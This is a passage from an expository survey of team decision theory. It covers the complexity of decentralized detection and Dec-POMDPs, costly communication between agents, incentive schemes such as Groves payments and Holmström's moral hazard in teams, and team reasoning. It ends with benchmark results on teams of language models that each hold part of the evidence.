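Radner's theorem does not apply, because it requires a convex cost and each detector can only report yes or no. Letting each detector report yes with any probability makes the choices continuous, but the expected cost is still not convex. If a signal is present, the reports "yes, no" and "no, yes" each cost 1. Halfway between them, each detector independently reports yes half the time. Exactly one detector then misses the signal with probability 1/2, and both miss it, at a cost of 20, with probability 1/4. The expected cost is 1/2 + 20/4 = 5.5, but a convex cost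 could be at most 1 at that point.

### Reports to a fusion centre

If each detector has m possible readings, there are 2²ᵐ possible pairs of rules. That is 16 pairs when m is 2, about a million when m is 10, and about a trillion when m is 20.

Most research on decentralized detection adds a fusion centre, which receives a short message from each sensor and makes one final decision. The usual aim is to minimize the probability that this decision is wrong. Suppose there are two sensors, and the centre declares a signal only if both report yes. If their readings are independent given whether a signal is present, each sensor needs only a threshold rule. It calculates how many times more likely its reading would be with a signal than without one, and reports yes if this ratio is high enough. A sensor with m possible readings has only m + 1 such rules, so when m is 10 there are 121 pairs to check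 instead of about a million. The two thresholds must still be chosen together, because the best threshold for one sensor depends on the other's.

Threshold rules can fail when the readings are related in other ways. In an example from Tsitsiklis, both sensors see the same number from 1 to 4, and higher numbers make a signal more likely. One sensor reports whether the number is 1 or 2, and the other reports whether it is 1 or 3. The fusion centre can work out the exact number from the two reports and combine it with its own information. With threshold rules, the sensors could divide the four numbers into at most three groups. The second sensor's report is useful as a code, even though it would be a poor verdict on whether there is a signal. Because the best rules may be codes of this kind, the search must again cover all 2²ᵐ pairs of rules.

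### Turning a logic puzzle into a team

Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that finding the best rules for a finite static team is NP-hard, even with two members, two decisions each and costs of only 0 or 1. This is strong evidence that no method, even one that avoids checking every pair of rules, can find the best pair quickly in every case.

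Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. These problems form the class P. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be converted into it by a polynomial-time method, called a reduction. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would therefore make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, and complexity theorists strongly believe that no such method exists.

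The simplest reduction that Tsitsiklis and Athans give uses three members and starts from a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every statement in a list, where a typical statement is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the team version, each member sees one letter and answers true or false. If all three see the same letter, they must give the same answer. If they see A, B and C in that order, they must not answer false, true, false, the only combination that breaks the statement. The team's loss is 1 if it breaks a requirement and 0 otherwise.

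Each member's rule is a list of answers, one for each letter. Members who see the same letter are required to give the same answer, which makes the three lists identical, and the other requirements make the shared list satisfy the puzzle. The team can therefore achieve a cost of zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 100 letters, the complete table of costs has eight million entries, which a computer can easily store, but there are about 10³⁰ possible lists.

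When two members each choose between two decisions, it is easy to find out whether a cost of zero is possible. Suppose that when member 1 sees 3 and member 2 sees 5, member 1 must not answer yes while member 2 answers no. Then if member 1 answers yes to 3, member 2 must answer yes to 5, which may force another answer, and so on. Following these chains soon shows whether the members can meet every requirement. If they cannot, they must break some, and finding the smallest number to break is NP-hard. Tsitsiklis and Athans used a problem of this kind to prove that two-sensor detection is hard, even when someone who saw both readings could always tell whether there was a signal.

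Even deciding whether a team can achieve zero cost becomes NP-complete with a third member, or when one of two members has a third decision to choose from. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982) proved the second result in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*. In a later paper, they noted that people usually attributed the extra difficulty of such problems to a loss of convexity, but that nobody had tried to explain this formally.

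The zero-cost question for two members becomes easy again if one member's reading reveals the other's. It also becomes easy if both members measure the same quantity with limited errors, so that a reading of 50 might mean that the other reading is between 47 and 53. A program can then work from one end of the scale to the other, keeping track of only a few answers at a time.

### The price of a message between helicopters

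The detectors act once. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes static teams like theirs as a simplification of decentralized Markov decision problems, in which the members act repeatedly on a changing system. Pynadath and Tambe study a team whose members act repeatedly and can also communicate, but incur a penalty for doing so.

In their example, the team's members are software agents that pilot two helicopters, an escort and a transport, across enemy territory. A radar stands at one of eight equally likely positions along the route, and the escort destroys it when it gets there. Until then the transport must fly low, at half speed, to avoid detection. In each period the transport decides how to fly, and after destroying the radar the escort decides whether to send a message that the way is clear. The state of the world includes the radar's position and whether the transport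 notices its destruction. Both agents can see where both helicopters are. Their common payoff is a reward for each period that a helicopter spends at the destination, minus the cost of any message.

In Pynadath and Tambe's general model, the reward in each period is the sum of two parts:

R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ).

Here s is the state of the environment, a lists the members' ordinary actions and σ lists their messages. R_Σ is never positive, so a message is worth sending only if it improves later actions. In the model, messages arrive instantly and without errors, and members remember everything they have seen and heard.

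For the helicopters, the value of the message depends on where the radar was. The message saves the transport nine periods of flying if the radar was at position 1, but only five if it was at position 8, because less of the journey is left. The average over the eight positions is seven.

### How hard the repeated problem is

Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the difficulty of finding the best plan depends on what the members see and what their messages cost.

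| What the members observe | No messages, or costly ones | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each member sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, they may not know the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is like NP, except that writing down and checking the guess may take exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

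When messages are free, the members should tell one another everything, because extra information never lowers a team's best payoff. The team then has the same problem as a single decision maker with all the observations. When messages are costly, the general problem is at least as hard as when there are none, because it includes cases where messages cost too much to be worth sending. The bottom row shows that an easier problem can leave the team worse off. Switching off every sensor would make the best plan easier to find, but the team would probably earn less.

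The results for teams without messages build on *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues. The paper defined the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), now a standard model of such teams. The model specifies how the members' joint actions affect the probabilities of the next state, what each member is likely to observe, and the reward they share. Each member's rule assigns an action to each possible history of their own observations. The number of possible histories multiplies with every period, so even writing down a plan can take exponential time.

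Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding out whether two members can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete when the number of periods is smaller than the number of states. This holds even if the members' combined observations always reveal the current state. The proof converts a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles that must match their neighbours into a decision problem for two members. Each member learns the position of one randomly chosen square, one binary digit at a time, and then names the tile that belongs there. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of compatible answers only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole grid. The puzzle's description is short, but with 20 digits for each coordinate, the grid has about a trillion squares.

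The NP-hardness of static teams rules out a fast general method only if P and NP are different. The result for Dec-POMDPs shows that no polynomial-time method can solve all of them, even if P and NP are equal, because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different.

### When the escort should send its message

Pynadath and Tambe compared ways of deciding when to communicate by fixing the helicopters' flying rules and varying only the escort's rule for sending the message. They tested 121 combinations of the penalty for sending the message and the transport's chance of noticing the explosion.

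Two of the rules came from *joint intentions* theory, an account of teamwork in which a member who learns that the team has reached a shared goal must make sure that everyone knows it. Jennings's version always sends the message. STEAM, a system that Tambe had built earlier, sends it only if

τ · C_mt > C_c.

Here τ is the probability that the other member has not noticed, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion and C_c is the cost of the message. Pynadath and Tambe tried a low and a medium value for C_mt. They measured each rule's loss against a "locally optimal" rule. Under that rule, when the escort destroys the radar, it works out whether sending the message immediately would raise the expected payoff.

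| Escort's rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never send | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always send | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low C_mt | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium C_mt | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always sending the message does worst when the penalty for sending is high and the transport would notice the explosion anyway, while never sending it does worst when the penalty is low and the transport would not notice. STEAM usually does about as well as the better of these two rules, but under any one combination of these conditions it must either always send the message or never send it.

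A small calculation shows how much this inflexibility reduces the payoff. The largest loss from silence is 0.700 and the message saves seven periods on average, so each period is worth 0.1. Suppose the transport never notices the explosion and sending a message lowers the payoff by 0.7. Then always sending and never sending earn the same on average. Sending only if the radar was at one of the first three positions, where the message saves eight or nine periods, earns 0.05 more.

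In many of the combinations, the locally optimal rule sometimes leaves the transport uninformed. The advice to always establish shared knowledge is therefore wrong for this team whenever the penalty for sending the message exceeds its benefit. These experiments showed that STEAM tends to send too many messages when the penalty is high and the transport is unlikely to notice the explosion. Earlier work had treated one case of too many messages from STEAM as an exception.

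Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the best of all communication rules, including those that let the escort delay its decision. When the transport is likely to notice the explosion, the best rule is for the escort to wait one period, see how far the transport moves, and send the message only if the transport is still flying slowly. Suppose the transport notices with probability 0.8, sending a message reduces the team's reward by 0.1, and informing a transport that missed the explosion adds 0.7. Compared with silence, sending at once gains 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.04 on average. Waiting gains 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.05 − 0.1) = 0.11, because the escort sends a message only if the transport missed the explosion, and the delay then loses only about 0.05.

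Over all the combinations, this search improved on the locally optimal rule by only 0.011 on average and by at most 0.120. It always took more than 150 minutes, while finding the locally optimal rule took less than five seconds.

An analysis that holds the flying rules fixed misses another improvement. The transport can see the escort, and the radar is never beyond position 8, so when the escort reaches position 9, the transport could conclude that the radar is gone and speed up without a message. If the transport never notices the explosion, this would save five periods on every flight, compared with the average of seven that a message saves. The helicopters could find this plan only by choosing their flying and communication rules jointly.

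### Finding good rules in practice

A hardness result describes the worst cases that a general method must handle, so particular teams may still be easy to solve. A computer can check the million pairs of rules for two detectors with ten possible readings each almost instantly, and threshold rules or Radner's theorem can make much larger problems manageable. A problem in P can still be hard in practice, because the number of states may be enormous.

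Because the best rules are hard to compute, a list of conditions that they must meet is of limited help. Tsitsiklis and Athans point out that either a great many rules will satisfy the conditions, or rules that satisfy them will be hard to find. They recommend looking for approximate methods and easier special cases. They also suggest letting members exchange some messages that the best plan would not need, because these can make good rules much easier to compute. A designer may therefore want to pay for a channel even when its value of information is zero.

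One common approximation improves one member's rule at a time until no rule changes. Tsitsiklis reports that this works well in practice for sensors with independent readings, usually after a reasonably small number of rounds. The cost never rises, but the method can stop at a poor plan. If the two detectors start by following their readings, the cost stays at 1.12. If detector 1 starts by always reporting yes, detector 2's best reply is always to report no, and the cost reaches 1.00 in one step. Trying several starting points reduces the risk of stopping at a poor plan and takes little extra computation.

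Designers can also limit themselves to rules of a convenient form. When the sensors are identical, making them all use the same rule greatly reduces the search, and Tsitsiklis reports that this often raises the probability of a wrong final decision only slightly or not at all. For the two detectors, however, requiring a common rule raises their lowest possible cost to 1.12, even if they may randomize.

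Common rules are easier to justify in large teams. Bayraktar and Kara (2026), in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, study teams whose members each get their own noisy readings of the same hidden state, from instruments of equal quality. The cost and the next state depend only on the current state, chance and the proportion of members who choose each action. They first solve the problem for an infinitely large team, where a common rule is enough if the members can randomize their actions independently. They then prove that the same rule is nearly optimal for a finite team with enough members.

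Randomizing helps here for the same reason it helped two people with the same instructions share out one job, and it works better in a large team. If half the members should choose yes and each tosses a coin, the proportion who choose yes typically differs from one half by about five percentage points with 100 members, and by about half a point with 10,000. Bayraktar and Kara's upper limit on the extra cost also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of members. But this limit also grows exponentially with the length of the history that the members use, and even the infinite team's common rule can be difficult to compute. The method is therefore best suited to large teams that need to remember only a little.

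## Employees whose interests or beliefs differ from the firm's

The team members described so far all want the same result, but a designer who works with people cannot count on that. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls starting work as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had built a linear program with thousands of variables to guide its investments, and Holmström, then 23, had to collect the data. People at the factories were suspicious and wanted to know which numbers would get their plans enough money. After some months, Holmström concluded that the project was misguided, partly because they might be gaming the model.

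### Paying managers to tell the truth

Groves asked in 1973 how the head of a firm could get employees to behave like a team. The members are the head and n division managers. Manager i sees local conditions sᵢ, reports to the head and makes a local decision dᵢ. The head may send messages back, and makes a decision d₀ that affects every division, such as how to share out a resource. The head wants to maximize expected total profit, but each manager wants to maximize their own expected pay, so they don't share an objective. The divisions affect one another only through the head's decision, and their local conditions are independent.

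If manager i simply keeps the division's profit vᵢ, the manager has every reason to choose dᵢ well, but may gain by lying to the head. Groves's remedy is to add a payment

Cᵢ = (the head's estimate of the profits of all the other units) − Aᵢ.

The head calculates the estimate from the reports, assuming everyone has followed the team-optimal rules. Aᵢ is a fixed charge and can be any number.

To see why this works, suppose the other managers follow the team's rules. A lie by manager i may change the head's decision, and with it the other divisions' profits. But the head knows that decision and has honest reports from the other divisions, so the estimate of their profits is still right on average. Manager i's expected pay is therefore

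E[vᵢ] + E[profits of all the other units] − Aᵢ = E[total profit] − Aᵢ.

Since Aᵢ is fixed, the manager can raise expected pay only by raising expected total profit, which is highest when the manager reports honestly and makes a good local decision. The argument requires local conditions to be independent. If they were related, a manager might learn more from a message the head passed on than the head did, and the head's estimate could then be wrong.

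Suppose a firm's furniture and toy divisions both want its one spare machine. Demand in each division is high or low with equal probability. The machine would earn 9 in furniture if demand there is high and 3 if it is low. In toys it would earn 6 if demand is high and 2 if it is low. The manager who gets the machine must also choose how many shifts to run, and choosing the wrong number reduces the earnings by 1. The head gives the machine to the division where, according to the reports, it would earn more.

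If both managers report honestly, the machine earns (9 + 9 + 6 + 3)/4 = 6.75 on average. If each manager keeps only their own division's profit, the furniture manager always reports high demand and so gets the machine every time, and the average falls to 6. The table shows expected pay under Groves's rule, before the fixed charge, when the other manager is honest.

| Manager and true demand | Pay after an honest report | Pay after a false report |
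|---|---|---|
| Furniture, high | 9 | 7.5 |
| Furniture, low | 4.5 | 3 |
| Toys, high | 7.5 | 6 |
| Toys, low | 6 | 5.5 |

For example, a furniture manager with low demand who reports honestly gets the machine half the time and then earns a profit of 3. The rest of the time, the machine goes to toys and the furniture manager receives a payment of 6. Choosing the wrong number of shifts would lower a manager's own profit by 1 and leave the payment unchanged, so the managers also choose the right number. In this example, honesty is best whatever the other manager reports, though the general theorem shows only that it is best when the others follow the team's rules.

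Groves also interprets the payments as prices. A furniture manager who takes the machine gives up a payment of 6 or 2, which is what the toy division would have earned with it. The toy manager would give up 9 or 3. Each manager's price is the loss to the rest of the firm, so the two divisions face different prices for the same machine. In the quadratic model that Groves and Radner had studied, identical enterprises face the same price schedule, which includes a quantity discount.

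Two better-known schemes can also produce team behaviour. The head could pay a wage only to employees who make the right decision, but would need to know the right decision already. The head could instead give each manager a fixed share of total profit, which requires the head to observe only that total. Under profit-sharing, though, the furniture manager's pay falls when the toy manager runs the wrong number of shifts, which does not happen under Groves's rule.

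### When effort is costly and nobody can see it

Foss and Lindenberg (2011), in *Teams, Team Motivation, and the Theory of the Firm*, contrast two 1972 uses of the word "team". Marschak and Radner's book assumed that team members share the same interests and beliefs. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote about people who produce something together, which makes each person's contribution hard to measure, and who would each like to leave the work to the others. Economists of the firm mostly followed Alchian and Demsetz. According to Ui, team theory saw limited use for more than a decade before interest revived.

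Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) established a limit on what such a group can achieve by dividing up its income. Suppose two partners run a bakery. Each hour either one works adds 8 to its income, and working *h* hours is as bad for a partner as losing *h*² in money. Together they would do best to work 4 hours each, for an income of 64 and a surplus of 64 − 16 − 16 = 32. But they see only the income, not each other's hours. If they split the income equally, a partner gains only 4 from working an extra hour, so each stops after 2 hours and the surplus falls to 24.

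Holmström proved that efficient effort cannot be an equilibrium under any sharing rule that always pays out exactly what the members produce. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's article, gives the full proof. The proof takes only a few lines when the shares change smoothly with income. Each partner alone bears the effort of their last hour, so they will work it only if their pay rises one for one with income. If income rose by 1, both partners' pay would then have to rise by 1, but they would have only 1 to share.

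Shares that jump at some level of income do not help either. If income comes in 1 short of 64, nobody can tell who slacked, so each partner must lose enough pay to deter slacking. Slacking by that amount would have saved a partner effort worth almost 1, so the two partners' combined pay must fall by almost 2, although there is only 1 less to distribute. With ten partners, it would have to fall by almost 10.

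The partners can escape the limit if someone else takes the money they do not receive. An outside owner could pay each partner 20 if income reaches 64, pay nothing if it falls short, and keep the rest. A partner who expects the other to work 4 hours will do the same, because 20 is more than the 16 needed to make up for the work. Alchian and Demsetz argued that firms exist so that someone can monitor the members of a team. As VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because the members no longer have to divide all their earnings among themselves.

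Under this solution, however, the owner can gain when a partner works less. The owner keeps 24 when both partners work their 4 hours, but would keep about 63 if one of them stopped six minutes early. The owner could secretly pay that partner 25 to stop early and still have more than 24 left. The contract is therefore safe only if the owner cannot interfere with the work.

In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found that if the members dislike risk, contracts that do not pay out all the income no longer guarantee efficient effort. But a contract that always pays it out can sometimes produce efficient effort by punishing every member except one, chosen at random, when output is low. This gamble deters risk-averse members more than a certain loss of the same average size would.

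Groves's result does not conflict with Holmström's, because Groves's managers bear no private cost when they report honestly or choose the right number of shifts. Any share of total profit, however small, therefore makes them want to maximize that profit. The furniture and toy managers could split all of the firm's profit equally, and honesty would still be best. An equal split does not work for the bakers, because each bears the full cost of an hour's work but receives only half of what it produces.

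Groves also did not require total pay to match total profit. Under his rule, with a fixed charge of 4 for each manager, the two managers together receive twice the firm's profit, less 8. When the machine earns 9, they receive 10, so the head has to add 1. When it earns 3, the head keeps the whole profit and the managers owe the head another 2. Groves remarked that one could treat the payments as indicators of success rather than money, in which case their total would not matter.

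In *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo (2017) modeled people in a continuing relationship who must both share what they know and work hard. If their private information is about how to produce, they can reach the best result without an outsider by giving some members shares of the output and having those members pay their colleagues bonuses in proportion to the shares. If it is about how burdensome each member finds the work, they need someone outside the group to absorb the difference between output and pay.

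In a team, information is valuable only if it improves somebody's decision. When interests differ, it can also be used to base pay on what people do. The bakers wouldn't need a clock that recorded their hours to choose how long to work, but it would be worth 8, because they could then pay each other for 4 hours and raise the surplus from 24 to 32. More generally, under Holmström's informativeness principle, from 1979, an extra signal is valuable exactly when it adds to what the existing signals reveal about someone's action. The signal need not be precise. *How to share it out* (2017) describes conditions under which a noisy ranking of the members' efforts is enough to overcome Holmström's limit.

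None of this means that firms should tie pay closely to results. At Ahlstrom, Holmström tried to make the factories compete for funds in something like a market, and he considers the attempt a failure. After 25 years of work on incentives, he thinks that strong financial incentives inside firms can do great harm, as at the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Groves's rule creates a very strong incentive, because each manager's expected pay rises one for one with the firm's expected profit. The rule also works only as well as the head's model of how each division makes its profit.

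### The same objective with different beliefs

Members with equal payoffs are not a team if they start with different beliefs. Suppose the two shop managers have the same cost function as before, with a weight of c = 1 on the gap between their prices, and each sees only the local xᵢ. Manager 1 believes that x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, and manager 2 believes that their correlation is 1/2. Manager 1 would like both managers to respond to local conditions at a rate of 1/2, while manager 2 would prefer 2/3.

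*An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models* (Başar, 1985) treats such problems as games and considers two ways of playing them. If the managers have equal standing, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each manager's rule is the best reply to the other's according to that manager's own beliefs. Here manager 1 responds at a rate of 1/2 and manager 2 at 5/8. If manager 1 can announce a rule first and stick to it, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader allows for how the follower will reply. Manager 1 then lowers the rate to 0.47, which brings manager 2's rate down to 0.62, closer to what manager 1 thinks is right.

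Leading reduces the expected cost from 1.031 to 1.029 under manager 1's beliefs, but raises it from 0.719 to 0.739 under manager 2's. In a team it would make no difference who announced a rule first, because both procedures produce the team-optimal rules.

When the shop managers had the same beliefs, their repeated replies always converged, because taking forecasts never increased the average difference between two rules. Taking forecasts can increase that difference when beliefs differ, for example if one manager thinks extreme conditions far more likely than the other does. To guarantee convergence, Başar therefore had to limit how far the beliefs may differ. With normal distributions, the Nash rules are still linear, but a leader's best rule generally is not. It is linear in this example because the managers disagree only about the correlation.

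### Rivals who can be treated as a team

Ui showed that the methods of team theory can also work for people whose payoffs differ if their game has a *potential function*, a single function of everyone's actions and the state of the world. Whenever one player alone changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Each player therefore has the same best replies as a member of a team whose common payoff is the potential, so the game's Bayesian Nash equilibria are that team's person-by-person optimal rules. If the potential is concave, one can use Radner's theorem, or the relaxed version by Krainak and his coauthors, to show that these rules maximize the potential's expected value.

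The bakers who split their income equally are an example. Partner i's payoff is 4(a₁ + a₂) − aᵢ², and the potential is

4(a₁ + a₂) − a₁² − a₂².

Its maximum is at 2 hours each, which is what the partners choose. They behave like a team that counts only half of the bakery's income.

Competing firms can have a potential as well. Suppose two firms make amounts a₁ and a₂ of the same product and sell it at a price of 12 − a₁ − a₂. Each knows its own cost per unit, cᵢ, which is 2 or 4 with equal probability, independently of the other's. The potential is

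(12 − c₁)a₁ + (12 − c₂)a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − a₁a₂.

This is concave, and maximizing its expected value gives the rule aᵢ = 4.5 − cᵢ/2 for both firms. A firm makes 3.5 units when its cost is low and 2.5 when its cost is high.

The potential differs from the firms' total profit. If both costs were known to be 3, each firm would make 3 units and together they would earn 18. They could earn 20.25 by making 2.25 units each, but the potential would fall from 27 to about 25.3. Solving a game as if the players were a team predicts what they will do, but the outcome may still be bad for them.

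Better information can therefore harm them, although it never lowers the highest expected potential. Suppose two neighbours each gain 2θa − a² from their own action a, where θ has mean 0 and variance 1, and each loses 2b² from the other's action b. If neither knows θ, both choose 0 and gain nothing. If both know θ, both choose θ, and on average each gains 1 from their own action and loses 2 from the other's. The expected potential rises from 0 to 2, while each neighbour's expected payoff falls from 0 to −1.

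Ui used the method to extend Jacques Crémer's finding about teams. When raising one member's action makes it more worthwhile to raise the other's, the team does better if both see the same imperfect reading than if they see separate, equally accurate ones. Ui found that this also holds in some games where the players' payoffs differ, and that the opposite holds in others.

Many games have no potential. A game with quadratic payoffs has one only if the effect of player 2's action on player 1's marginal payoff equals the effect of player 1's action on player 2's marginal payoff. This condition fails when a subordinate wants to match a manager's action but the manager does not care about matching the subordinate's.

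### Asking what "we" should do

Some philosophers and economists think that team theory is incomplete even when members share both payoffs and beliefs. In the opening example, two members earn 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report that the overwhelming majority of people choose A in experiments with games of this kind, but they argue that individual reasoning cannot justify the choice. A member should choose A if the other will choose it with a probability above 1/3, and B if the probability is lower. She cannot work out this probability from knowing that the other member is rational, because the other faces the same question. If each expects the other to choose A, both should choose A, and the same reasoning applies to B.

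The bakers with an outside owner have the same difficulty. If neither expects the other to work, neither will. A baker working alone would need 8 hours to bring in 64, and would bear a personal cost of 64 for a payment of 20.

Gold and Sugden use the prisoner's dilemma to show that sharing a payoff is not enough to ensure cooperation. Suppose two people get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 10. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Now suppose both care only about the average of the two payoffs, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if neither does and 5 if only one does. They are now a team, but a plan in which neither cooperates is still person-by-person optimal, because either person would lower the average from 6 to 5 by cooperating alone.

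Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold propose that members can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" In what Bacharach (1999) called *team reasoning*, a member works out which combination of actions is best by the team's objective, then does their own part. Gold and Sugden's version requires common knowledge that every member thinks of the group as a single agent, that every member wants the group's objective maximized, and that one combination is uniquely best. Each member can then conclude that they should do their part, without first predicting what the others will do. Members who reason this way look directly for the team-optimal rules and do not stop at rules that are only person-by-person optimal.

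The proponents disagree about how people come to reason this way. Bacharach thinks it depends on how people see a situation, which they do not choose, and some members may not see it as a problem for "us". Suppose each person in the averaged prisoner's dilemma sees it as a problem for "us" with probability ω, independently of the other, and otherwise does not cooperate. If those who see it this way cooperate, the expected payoff is 4ω² − 2ω + 6. This exceeds the 6 they can get by not cooperating only if ω is above 1/2.

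Sugden puts more weight on assurance. On his account, adopting team reasoning commits a member to act only if there is reason to believe that the others have adopted it too, much as a treaty may take effect only when enough countries have signed. In his later paper, *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), the members aim at their common interests and not at the maximum of a common utility function, which moves team reasoning further from Marschak and Radner's model. Foss and Lindenberg, who apply these ideas to firms, think that the motivation to work for a common goal is precarious and harder to maintain as a firm grows.

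A team theorist can reply that the members choose their rules together in advance, so they would agree on A. This is a good answer when an engineer programs all the members, because the engineer's choice determines what each of them does.

For people, the reply assumes that they can meet beforehand or hear from someone who speaks to them all, and that each will then follow the plan. The second assumption leaves part of the original puzzle unsolved, because if each member expected the other to ignore the plan and choose B, choosing B would still be best. In practice an agreement on A would hardly ever fail, since nobody gains by breaking it, but the theory doesn't explain why members would trust each other to keep it.

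Agreeing in advance can also settle a choice between equally good plans, which team reasoning cannot do. Gold and Sugden's argument reaches a conclusion only when one combination is uniquely best. Without a phone call, the two factory managers had two equally good plans, running only the north factory or running only the south one. Asking what "we" should do would not tell either manager whether to run, but a prior agreement would, even one reached by tossing a coin.

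## Language models that each hold part of the evidence

When an engineer programs every member of a team, the engineer doesn't have to pay the members or trust them to follow the plan. Teams of language models, which are programs trained to continue text, come close to this case. An engineer can give several copies of one model the same task and objective, but has to instruct them in ordinary language and cannot directly choose the rule that turns what each copy reads into what it writes.

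In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) test and train such teams on problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. The members of a team are several participants, each run by a language model, and an agent that gives the final answer. Their decisions are the questions and messages they write and the final answer. The state of the world is what the relevant documents contain, and each participant sees only part of it. The members communicate in written messages of limited length, and their common objective is the score of the final answer.

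### Finding the facts that a decision needs

One problem asks for the payroll tax due on a list of payments to workers. The facts the team needs include George's payment of $5,012. Without it, the tax could be any of several amounts, and the team can't be sure which is correct.

More generally, a set of facts is sufficient if one decision is best in every situation that fits those facts. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one fact makes it insufficient. There can be more than one minimal set. For the two factories at the start, either factory's cost is sufficient on its own, which is why a second phone call was worth nothing.

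Nobody can list every situation that fits a set of documents, so Park and colleagues use an approximate test. They start with a known correct answer and find the passages that support it. A language model then checks that the passages together are enough to determine the answer, removes them one at a time, and keeps those whose removal leaves the answer in doubt. Pairs of human raters examined 20 of the resulting sets. Both raters judged every set sufficient, and in 18 sets both judged every fact necessary. The test is looser for problems that ask for a repair to a program, because many different repairs can work.

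### What the team loses

Park and colleagues compare three arrangements for the same problem. In the first, one model receives all the facts and answers. In the second, each participant receives one fact, and a coordinator questions the participants one at a time before answering. In the third, the participants receive excerpts from the documents instead, so the participant that was told about George's $5,012 in the second arrangement must now find it in a long text.

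They ran eight models on 341 problems from 12 collections of documents. Splitting the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, a drop they call the communication gap. Having to find the facts lowered it by a further 19.9 points, which they call the retrieval gap. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the collections and the average for all 12.

| Source of the problems | One model with all the facts | Team with the facts split | Team that must find the facts |
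|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4 | 72.5 | 62.9 |
| Tax cases | 63.6 | 37.2 | 8.1 |
| Companies' annual reports | 62.5 | 46.6 | 22.9 |
| Medical records | 79.3 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Questions about program code | 49.2 | 34.8 | 8.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 63.4 | 40.5 | 20.6 |

The average depends heavily on which models it includes. GPT-5.5, the most successful of the eight, fell only from 94 to 78 per cent when the facts were split, and about half of that loss came from the two software collections. But Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which favours that model.

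Part of the communication gap also comes from formatting. In the legal problems, some agents gave replies that the testing software could not read, and two Claude models wrote nearly all of them. Counting only the runs that ended in a readable answer cuts the gap on these problems from 25.5 points to 20.5.

In practice, the alternative to a team is often one model that reads all the documents, and the team compares better with that model than with one given the facts. GPT-5.5 solved 93 per cent of the tax problems when it received the facts, but only 40 per cent when it received everyone's documents. A team that divided the same documents solved 22 per cent. On the contracts, the team solved 90 per cent and the single reader 87 per cent. On the medical records, the team solved 38 per cent and the single reader 31 per cent. The differences on the contracts and medical records are small enough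 to be chance.

### Why the best rules would lose nothing

If agents can send exact messages without limit, each can pass on its fact, and the final decision maker can do as well as the single model. In theory there should also be no retrieval gap, because an excerpt that contains a fact gives an agent at least as much information as the fact alone. Both gaps therefore come from the agents' rules and the limits on their messages. Even the single model failed 37 per cent of the time when it had facts that settle the answer, so its own rule was far from the best.

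Tight message limits hurt performance. In a test of GPT-5.5 on legal problems about contracts and lawsuits, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. Raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain. The facts in these problems average 104 tokens, so the limit stopped mattering once it was about as long as a typical fact.

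Park and colleagues name three assumptions of classical theory that do not hold for these agents. The first is that someone can compute the best rules for all the members before they start. Even for ordinary teams, this often takes too much computation. A language model's rules come from its earlier training, and the designer can only influence them.

The second assumption is that members are aware of all the information they have been given. In the theory, an agent whose excerpt includes George's payment has observed that payment. In the tax cases, an excerpt averages about 11,000 tokens, and the agent may not notice the payment.

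The third is that members can pass on everything they know. Their messages can also be wrong. In one run, an agent attributed a revenue of $169.2 billion to the wrong division of a company. Team theory can handle unreliable messages when the members know how likely each error is, as in Dessein and Santos's model of a firm, but nobody knows those probabilities for mistakes like this one.

### Who speaks and what the coordinator asks

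Park and colleagues tried five ways of organizing the conversation. In three, the participants spoke in a fixed order, chose the next speaker themselves or all replied at once. In the other two, a coordinator questioned one participant at a time or sent everyone the same question. Which method worked better depended on who held which facts.

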